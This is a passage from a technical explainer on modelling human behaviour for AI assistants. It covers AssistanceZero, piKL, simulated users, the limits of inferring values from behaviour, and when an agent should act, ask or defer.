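Suppose the clone gives 90% to an action worth 1 and 10% to an action worth 2. At β = 1, the combined model raises the better action to 23%, so the person's habitual action is still the more likely one. piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, reaches a similar compromise with a tree search that looks for high-reward actions but starts with those that are likely under the clone. piKL needs both recordings and a reward that a computer can calculate.

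### AssistanceZero and its Minecraft task

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several of these approaches on one task. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's moves. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one for each mistake. Here θ is the blueprint, which has more than 10^400 possibilities, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20.

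The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. It had to use the same noisy score to learn both what the person was building and how to help. An assistant that doesn't yet know what the house should look like mostly places wrong blocks, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, its assistant built only about 7% of the house.

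The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting. It uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far. For each position in the grid, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types, and together these probabilities serve as the belief about θ. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.

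To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a tree search over possible continuations. At each simulated step it picks an assistant action, draws a human reply from the network's predictions and scores the pair by averaging over possible houses:

R̂(a^H, a^R) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

where h is the history of the game, including these latest actions. The score adds up block by block, so the network needs only 11,000 probabilities, rather than one for each possible house. During training, the algorithm can compare its predictions with the true blueprint and the partner's actual moves, so it gets direct feedback on both. It also trains the network's suggestions to match the actions that the search preferred.

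The AssistanceZero assistant, partnered with a cloned human model, built 27% of the house and cut the partner's block actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off search after training. A version without memory gave no help, as one would expect if the assistant has to work out the house from the partner's earlier moves.

### Eight human models compared

Laidlaw and colleagues then built eight human models to find out which one to train with. Two learned to build houses purely for reward, one using AlphaZero and the other using PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann-rational choice. Three were clones that learned to imitate five people, who played 18 games in total, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three models each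 combined one of the clones with piKL's planning.

The researchers scored predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −log P(a) over the actions people took, so a lower score is better. They also let each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its pace with that of real people. The table shows both reward-based models, along with the clone and piKL models that used all the data.

| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
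|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this work, a score of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 20,000 or so conceivable actions would score about 9.9, which is better than PPO's score. PPO did so badly because it gave high probability to efficient moves, and people often made other moves.

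The clone predicted best but built too slowly, probably because its errors accumulated. piKL came close to the best prediction score and to the human pace, but the match in pace is partly a result of tuning. When the researchers gave reward more weight, piKL built 39% of the house in three minutes but predicted people less well, at 2.28. When they kept it closer to the clone, its score improved to 1.91 but it built only 21%. They chose a setting in between, partly because it matched the human pace.

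Memory also mattered for the clones. A version given only the current situation scored 2.13 instead of 1.89. People differ in skill and habits, and a model that uses someone's earlier moves can account for these differences. The function π_H(a | s, θ) leaves out history, which makes the mathematics easier but loses this information.

Finally, the researchers trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best overall, even though the clone had the highest prediction accuracy.

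They then tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the combined piKL model with 16 real players. Each player built the same house five times, once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. The players didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with it than when building alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

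This is good evidence that the whole method can help people, but weaker evidence for piKL in particular, because no player tried an assistant trained with any other human model. The imitation-trained assistant also had at most a few hours of one expert's play to learn from. Every player had an exact blueprint, which few people have when they ask for software.

### A language model in the user's place

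For an open-ended task such as programming, nobody can compute Q for every message a developer might send, and recordings cover only some projects. A designer can instead prompt a language model to act as the user. Laidlaw and colleagues propose this for training language-model assistants, possibly after tuning the simulated user on real chats. This needs little more than a description of the person and the task, but the simulated user repeats the language model's mistakes about how people behave.

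One such mistake is to overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had human answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with the model's predictions at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule less closely but matched people even less well. Its answers came closer to the human ones when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead.

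Designers can easily miss this error because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A simulated user can therefore seem realistic to a reviewer and still choose differently from real users.

The same tendency appears in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best answer is 22, and each further step of this reasoning brings it closer to zero. Winning depends on judging how many steps the others will take. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 16 versions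 of the game that earlier researchers had run with people. The models adjusted to descriptions of their opponents, but all except Llama typically chose lower numbers than people had.

The published version of the study included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to be more logical than people are.

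Several tests of newer models record the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how they model people. These tests are still relevant to simulated users, because Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked GPT-4o to predict a participant and when they asked it to act as one. Ge and colleagues gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a perfect payoff maximiser. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, though the problems were of a kind that tends to bring out human departures from payoff maximisation. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between related open models pointed to training in mathematical reasoning as a main cause.

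*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials where gambling had the higher average payoff and in 3% of trials where it had the lower one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. But the pattern does not hold for every kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while large advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

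A model can also get a person's choice right for the wrong reason. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model picked the premium product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. A theory of human choice predicts that such a context makes buyers care less about price and more about quality. Ten of the models could be analysed for these two changes, and only 26% of the model-context pairs showed both. A simulated customer built on such a model might respond realistically to a gift card but not to a price rise.

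More reasoning does not reliably make a language model better at simulating people. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, ran negotiations among five language-model agents, with an authority ready to decide whatever they left unresolved. With the models' built-in reasoning switched on, none of 135 negotiations ended in agreement. Simple hand-coded agents that followed textbook concession strategies agreed in most runs under the same rules. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found almost no gain from a built-in thinking mode when simulating users, but small models improved when the researchers directed the models' reasoning to the user's profile, history and way of deciding. Training also matters. In *OdysSim* (2026), a small model trained on human behaviour imitated users better than some leading assistants.

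Even an accurate simulated user may represent only one kind of person. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with leading models in a game about racing to develop AI, and found more variety among the people. The opponent's last move best predicted a person's next move. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose choices depended on the same factors as people's, in the same order.

### What the person believes about the AI

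People also watch their AI partner and adjust to what they think it will do. Yu and colleagues give the example of a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. If the agent expects the person to go to the hydrant because it is closer, the agent will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the agent can head for the hydrant itself, and the person will fetch the extinguisher instead.

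To plan this way, the agent needs a model of the person's belief about its goal g. Yu and colleagues assume that people use Bayes' rule too:

B(g | what the agent did) ∝ λ(g) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g)

Here λ(g) is what the person expected before the agent moved, and π is how they think an agent with goal g would act. The researchers used their clone for π, which assumes that people expect the agent to move much as a person would.

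They tested the idea with 300 workers, who each watched sequences of four to eight moves by an agent and guessed its goal. When the agent took the shortest path or copied human behaviour, the workers guessed correctly only about 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. The researchers then trained agents with a bonus for moves that would reveal their goal to an observer. Workers guessed these agents' goals much more accurately, especially when the bonus used the clone-based belief model.

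People's guesses about ordinary moves were so noisy that a system could not reliably tell what a particular person believed. The belief model was more useful for choosing moves that most people would understand.

In a further experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent. The player and the agent scored if they reached matching goals, but they couldn't talk to each other. The agent that modelled people's beliefs did best, and significantly better than one that modelled only their behaviour.

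In simulations, the belief-modelling agent did better than the behaviour-modelling agent when its partner tried to read its goal (0.77 against 0.66), but worse when the partner paid no attention to it (0.58 against 0.63). Similarly, a coding agent that signals its plans through its early edits will gain nothing from doing so if the developer isn't looking at them.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people come to such games with expectations specific to language models. A designer who starts with a blank expectation λ(g) may therefore misjudge how people will interpret the system's first moves.

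### When a crude model is enough

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* why a more detailed human model is not always better. They consider an app that helps someone keep up a tiring programme such as physical therapy. At each step, the app can do nothing, make the exercise feel less of a burden, or help the person give more weight to the future, for example by having them imagine it vividly. Either effect lasts one step.

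The chainworld model of human behaviour represents the patient as a position on a line that runs from the start of the programme to recovery. At each position the patient either exercises, which is a burden, or skips, which risks losing progress or dropping out. The patient plans perfectly but may discount the future heavily.

A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose every session moves the patient one step forward and costs 1, recovery is worth 10, and giving up is worth 0. With d sessions to go, carrying on is worth

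V(d) = 10·γ^d − (1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

For a patient with γ = 0.5, this is 1 with two sessions left and −0.5 with three, so they exercise only when they are within two sessions of recovery. If the app can temporarily raise γ to 0.8, exercising becomes worthwhile with up to four sessions left. The app should therefore leave the patient alone when one or two sessions remain and intervene when three or four remain. With five or more left, this intervention won't work.

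Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan in any chainworld has these three zones, though some may be empty. They also prove that if the best plan for a more complicated patient has the same three zones, some chainworld leads to exactly that plan. In that case, the app loses nothing by using the simpler model, even if it predicts the patient's behaviour badly. Such patients include those whose motivation grows as they approach the goal and some who may drop out for any of several reasons.

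The researchers also simulated patients who broke the model's assumptions. When the violations were mild, the chainworld app beat the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests. In one test, patients chose by the Boltzmann rule. At β = 20, the app scored −7.2 by the sixth attempt at the programme, against −16.0 for the best alternative. At β = 5, where patients made more mistakes, the app lost its advantage, scoring −24.3 against −23.4. The app did clearly worse than the best alternative when it measured progress towards recovery wrongly.

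No real patients took part, and the researchers say that psychologists have yet to verify the model. The result also depends on the app having only three interventions to choose from, which means that many different patients need the same one. The Minecraft assistant chooses among thousands of actions that have to fit around the player's own, so it can make much more use of detailed predictions.

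### Criteria for choosing

A designer can start by listing the decisions that depend on the human model. If a coding agent uses it only to decide whether to send a reminder, a model with a few readable parameters may be enough. An agent that edits files while the developer is editing them needs to predict individual actions. If the system will also use the model to infer the person's values, the designer should be stricter about its biases, because errors in the model carry over into the inferred values.

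The amount of data then narrows the choice. Yu and colleagues' clone learned from 136,000 decisions, while a therapy app may get only tens or hundreds of interactions with a patient. A Boltzmann model or one with a named bias suits such small samples. Cloning is a good option when there are many recordings of the same task, and piKL is a good option when the designer can also compute the reward. When the task is too open-ended for cloning or piKL, a prompted language model is often the practical option.

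The designer should check a prompted user against records of real users before training an assistant on it. Kim and colleagues found that real developers seldom state the behaviour they want in their opening message. If a simulated developer routinely did so, the assistant would be trained for users it will rarely encounter.

Whichever model the designer picks, it should leave some probability for actions it doesn't expect. One way is to mix it with random choice:

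P(a) = (1 − ε) · π_H(a | s, θ) + ε / |A|

where |A| is the number of possible actions and ε is small, perhaps 0.01. A single surprising action then lowers the probability of the person's real goal without ruling it out.

It also helps to train an assistant with each plausible human model and test it with the others, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. If two models lead to the same assistant behaviour, the designer can use the one that takes fewer resources. Where the behaviour differs, recordings of real people in those situations are the most useful data to collect next.

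## Inferring what the person wants from what they do

A system can infer someone's values from their actions by using Bayes' rule and a model of human behaviour. When the values take the form of a reward function, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Its conclusions can depend heavily on β, which is how reliably the model assumes the person acts on their values.

Suppose a system gives 90% probability to "this person prefers A by one unit" and 10% to "this person prefers B by one unit". The person then picks B once. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who prefers A by one unit picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e^β). At β = 5 this is 0.7%, while someone who prefers B picks it 99.3% of the time. The new belief in A is

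0.9 · 0.007 / (0.9 · 0.007 + 0.1 · 0.993) ≈ 0.06

The system was 90% sure the person preferred A and is now 94% sure they prefer B. If it had assumed β = 0.5, it would have expected someone who prefers A to pick B 38% of the time, and it would still be about 85% sure the person prefers A.

Each pick of B divides the odds on A by e^β, and each pick of A multiplies them by the same amount. A system that assumes β = 5 switches to B as soon as B is one pick ahead, while one that assumes β = 0.5 switches only when B is five picks ahead. If the person prefers A and has a β of 0.5, B will be ahead after three choices about 32% of the time, and the system that assumed β = 5 will wrongly conclude that the person prefers B.

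Underrating someone's reliability does less damage. The system takes longer to recognise a person who firmly wants B, but one slip doesn't mislead it. Over hundreds of choices, both systems would reach the right answer about this person, who picks A more often than B, but a coding assistant rarely sees a developer make the same choice even ten times.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from biases

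More observation helps here because the system already knows roughly how the person chooses. Without that knowledge, it may never learn what they want. At β = 1, someone who prefers A by one unit picks A 73% of the time. Someone with β = −1, who tends to choose what they like less, also picks A 73% of the time if they prefer B by one unit. The rule depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so the system can't tell these two people apart, however many choices it observes.

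Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They define a planner as the function that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is short, because one planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

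This is why viewing records alone can't show whether the late-night viewer in the second section loves the videos or has trouble stopping. Observing the viewer in more situations wouldn't settle it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the system can correctly predict what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out empty explanations, such as "the person wants to do exactly what they do". Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward together. With a little extra code, any such program can generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that description produces an empty explanation, so empty explanations are about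 as short as any explanation can be.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward describes someone who wants the opposite and always acts against what they want. The resulting program predicts identical behaviour and is barely longer. These proofs require a programming language that can express such steps briefly, as ordinary languages can.

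Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is longer than the empty ones. It would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption is that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. This alone determines which of two options the system infers a person prefers. With an exact value for β, the system can also infer how strong the preference is. Someone who picks A 73% of the time prefers it by one unit if β is 1, and by two units if β is 0.5.

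An error in β therefore stretches or shrinks all the inferred values without changing their order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, given unlimited data, this is the only error a Boltzmann learner can make and still rank every possible way of behaving correctly. If the system needs to know only the best way to behave, it can learn this from any person who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. A learner that assumes people always choose perfectly cannot tolerate any error about how they choose.

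A short-sighted person doesn't meet even the looser condition, because the action they take most often may be poor in the long run. Designers could try to learn such biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the human model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

Even with a correct human model, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, which attaches an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each situation s. Adding

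γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

to the reward for each action changes none of the person's choices, because whatever they gain on entering a situation they pay back on leaving it. Econometricians often remove this freedom by setting the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every situation. This gives a single answer, but it can be wrong. If someone hates waiting in one particular situation, the learner will conclude that they like the alternatives more than they do.

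This ambiguity is harmless while the system works in the setting where it learned the values, but Skalse and Abate prove that it can do harm elsewhere. Suppose someone often drives down a back road that is dry half the time and flooded half the time. Their choices show that the drive is worth 5 to them on average. It may be worth 5 whether the road is dry or flooded, 10 when dry and 0 when flooded, or 0 when dry and 10 when flooded if they enjoy driving through water. If the council fixes the drains, an assistant planning their route needs to know which is true, but it can't work that out from their past driving.

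Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner can be badly wrong if its discount factor γ differs even slightly from the person's. A reward can contain a very large part that cancels out at one value of γ and so has no effect on behaviour. At a slightly different γ, that part no longer cancels and can outweigh the rest of the reward. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and a designer might reasonably doubt that many people have rewards like this.

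### What a wrong human model costs

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the learner made misleading inferences when its model of the human was wrong, but when it correctly modelled someone's biases, it could infer their values more easily than a rational person's.

One of their tasks was a simulated car merging into traffic, where the driver had one of four equally likely sets of values. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their values were, so even with the right model, the learner typically gave the true values a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This difference in behaviour raised the typical probability to about 50%.

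Noise can help in the same way. A perfect chooser always picks the better option, whether it is better by one unit or two. At β = 1, a person picks it 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 88% when it is better by two, so a learner that sees enough choices can work out how strongly the person prefers it. In tests on small random tasks, every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, which weighs losses differently from gains, had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person, given enough data.

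The learner needs a precise model of the bias to gain this benefit. The damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice was much larger than the differences between biases. A model of a similar bias still avoided much of the harm. In one test, the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the learner assumed they discounted the future gradually, and it still did better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice.

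*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very large error in inferring what they want. The proof applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever, and uses a carefully constructed hypothetical person. This person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under certain values they are hugely more likely (a billion times, in the paper's example) to take the actions that the system happened to record. The range of affected actions can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but all the evidence falls inside it.

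The paper's reassuring result rules out such people. It assumes that exactly one set of values fits the data best, and that behaviour responds smoothly to values. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply behaviour responds to values. The paper includes a simple navigation task in which the smoothness assumption fails, so a designer can't take it for granted.

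The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If a person's discount factor is 0.8 but the model assumes 0.9, and there are five actions with rewards of at most 1, the paper's formula guarantees only that D is below 50. A model that guessed at random among the five actions would have a D of at most 1.6.

The experiments gave more encouraging results than the formula. Ten people flew a simulated lunar lander towards a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone to imitate these flights, then gave the learner models of the pilots that mixed the clone with a near-optimal pilot. The learner's error shrank as the clone's share of the mix grew. But designers usually have no accurate model to mix in, so their own progress may be less steady.

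Skalse and Abate found that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. The reassuring bound differs because it covers only a limited family of rewards in which the data are enough to identify one answer, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including those with huge parts that cancel out. A designer can exclude such rewards by giving the system a short list of plausible values, but the list may leave out what the person wants, as with the robot in the first section that had no concept of keeping cups close to the table.

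### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

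The mistake enters through the bottom of the Boltzmann formula, which adds up all the options in a set C:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ_{c′ ∈ C} exp(β · r_θ(c′))

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the shopper wants value or flashy packaging, each type prefers its own packet by one unit, and β is 2. If both packets are in C, buying the flashy one raises the probability that the shopper wants flashy packaging to 88%. If C contains only the packet that the shopper noticed, both types would have bought it, so the probability stays at 50%. A coding assistant can make the same mistake if it infers that a developer prefers a slow library when it is the only one they know.

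Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors cancel out on average when the robot is as likely to imagine too many options as too few, and the person would choose the same thing either way. The largest losses in their simulations came when each side had options the other lacked and the best one was only on the robot's list. The person then picks the best option they have. If that is the worst option on the robot's list, the robot concludes that they want the opposite of what they do want.

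In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean "the place to finish". The best route avoided lava and never reached the goal, so the person took a long route through some lava instead. The robot assumed that they had considered the safe route and rejected it, so it learned badly wrong values. Designers can reduce this risk by recording what was on the person's screen when they chose, though the person may not have noticed everything on it.

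### People who act and people who teach

The person described so far acts as if nobody were learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person literal. A pedagogic person also chooses actions to teach the system what they want, as in the paperclip example in the first section. A robot can interpret someone's actions by assuming that the person is either literal or pedagogic.

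Their example is a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It starts with even odds and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks grass or pavement at random, so a robot that assumes the person is literal lowers its belief that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic person would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was in fact literal, that certainty is unjustified.

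Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mismatch gives the worse outcome in any game where both players share a reward. Write U(person, robot) for the reward, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

Each step follows from a definition. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with them as the literal robot does. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, because the point of teaching is to improve on literal behaviour. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The proof holds even if people are irrational, as long as their attempts to teach don't make things worse.

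They then tested the idea on data from 60 online participants, who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or costly. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their moves and earn them a bonus. The theory predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best with the second group, but even with this group it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

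The pedagogic robot used a leading model of how people teach, tuned to these participants, that predicted their moves fairly well. Milli and Dragan found evidence that the participants varied in how much they taught, which hurt the pedagogic robot more. But the robot's performance didn't change when it could estimate how pedagogic each person was. A model can predict most moves and still be wrong about the few that distinguish one set of values from another.

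In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic assumption. They consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks already stand in a column, and each of them will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. This is the only good move for the wide shape but one of two equally good moves for the tall one. A literal robot's belief in the wide shape therefore rises to at most

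2 · 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 33%

and it puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way it builds the tall shape, so someone who wants the wide one has no way to get it. A robot that expects teaching does better. It reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have made this clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape.

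Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal, and takes little computation, in games where each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. They respond to Milli and Dragan by arguing that such a robot gives people more control, regardless of how accurate its model is. The table uses the rules of the block game to check this. It shows how often each pair would build the right shape if 20% of people want the wide one, the literal person chooses at random between equally good moves, and the pedagogic person always sends the right signal.

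| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that assumes a literal person | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that assumes a pedagogic person | 60% | 100% |

The figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, and 60% is the worst result. But the ranking isn't enough to decide which robot to build. In this game, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. The literal robot gets its 80% while failing everyone who wants the wide shape. Someone who wants the highest average success in the worst case would choose the literal robot, while someone who wants every user to be able to get what they want might choose the pedagogic one.

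The pedagogic person in the table is also close to perfect. The proof needs a person who chooses with almost no errors, starts from the same probabilities as the robot and works out how a literal robot would respond. If the literal robot has a β of 5, sending the right signal gains the person only about 0.07 points, because the robot will probably build the tall shape whatever the person does. A person who also has a β of 5 would then send the right signal only about 59% of the time. The paper tested its method by calculation, without human participants.

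### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly could develop their signals through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistance game with many rounds, in which the person may want something different each time. They give the first efficient methods with a guarantee for this setting.

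Good joint strategies are hard to find because there are so many possibilities. With ten possible wants and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 ways to pair a rule for the person with a rule for the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that each extra option adds less than the one before, which lets an algorithm find a good pair without checking them all. The person's algorithm changes strategy rarely, and the assistant's adapts quickly enough to keep up.

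Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. The shortfall from that level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, or T^(−1/2) if the two agree on a code at the start. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 rounds would bring it to 0.1, or 0.01 with a code. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same.

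The guarantee depends on a very cooperative person, who has to run the specified algorithm, including a simulation of the best joint strategy. The assistant must also see the exact reward after every round, and few developers would score every patch. The person's wants may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits when wants can respond to earlier rounds. The "mind changers" in Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions, who redirect the work midway, may break this condition if the agent's first draft changes their mind.

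### People who can't rank their options

All these methods assume that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or values both equally. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) challenge this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A developer may be unable to say whether they prefer a faster program or one that is easier to maintain. This is different from a tie. Making the faster program slightly faster should break a tie, but the developer may still be unable to choose.

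Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a system forces a person to choose between options they can't compare, it will mistake them for irrational. A developer may pick speed on Monday and maintainability on Thursday, and the system will treat the reversal as an error. If it then lowers its estimate of β, which measures how reliably the developer's choices follow their preferences, it will also give less weight to choices the developer feels strongly about. Companies that train language models on human ratings often collect data this way, asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say they can't compare the two.

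The usual alternative is to describe the person with several utility functions. The system concludes that they prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. For example, a program that is faster and equally easy to maintain is an improvement, but one that is faster and harder to maintain is neither better nor worse.

One defence of the standard approach is that the belief b(θ) already contains many utility functions, and an assistant has to act. Averaging over the belief gives it a complete ranking to act on, even if the person has none. This is reasonable for small, reversible decisions, but it treats a gap in someone's preferences as uncertainty that more observation should reduce, even though observation can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist. Averaging also lets the assistant use a tiny gain in speed to settle a question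 that the developer had left open.

An assistant can avoid some of this by accepting "I can't choose between these" as an answer and recording it separately from a tie. Some people will give that answer just to save effort, so the assistant could check by offering a clearly improved version of one option. If the person takes it at once, they were probably close to indifferent. If they still can't choose, that is some evidence that their preferences don't rank the two options.

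## Deciding whether to act, ask or defer

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clear out the old accounts". Based on its model of the developer, the agent assigns a 70% probability to the developer meaning accounts that customers have closed and 30% to accounts unused for a year. It can delete one of the two groups, ask which one the developer meant, or leave the accounts alone.

### When a question is worth its cost

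Say the right deletion is worth 10 to the developer, and a wrong one that nobody can undo costs 20. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a question costs 1 in time and attention. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, it can expect

0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 20 = 1

If the agent asks and the developer answers correctly, the agent will delete the right group every time. That is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

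The general rule compares the best action after the answer with the best action now. For a question q, the value of information is

VoI(q) = E_answer[max_a E(U(a, θ) | answer)] − max_a E(U(a, θ))

and the agent should ask if this is more than the question costs. Here the expected result rises from 1 to 10, so the question would be worth asking at any cost below 9. If the agent's probabilities are right, VoI is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. But an answer that couldn't change what the agent does is worth nothing, however much it reveals about the developer.

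Now suppose the agent keeps a backup, so that the developer can have a wrong deletion put right for a cost of 2. Acting is then worth

0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · (10 − 2) = 9.4

which beats asking. A question costs the developer 1 every time, while corrections cost 2 but are needed only 30% of the time.

This assumes that the developer will notice a wrong deletion. If they notice with probability d, and an unnoticed mistake is still worth −20, acting is worth 1 + 8.4d. Acting is then better than asking only if d is above about 95%.

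People's answers can be wrong too. Suppose the mistake is permanent again, and the developer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, perhaps because they misread the question. If they say "closed accounts", the agent's belief in that reading rises to 90%, and it should delete them. If they say "unused accounts", its belief in that reading reaches only 63%. Deleting them would lose about 1 on average, so it should leave the accounts alone. Asking is therefore worth

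0.56 · 10 − 0.06 · 20 − 1 = 3.4

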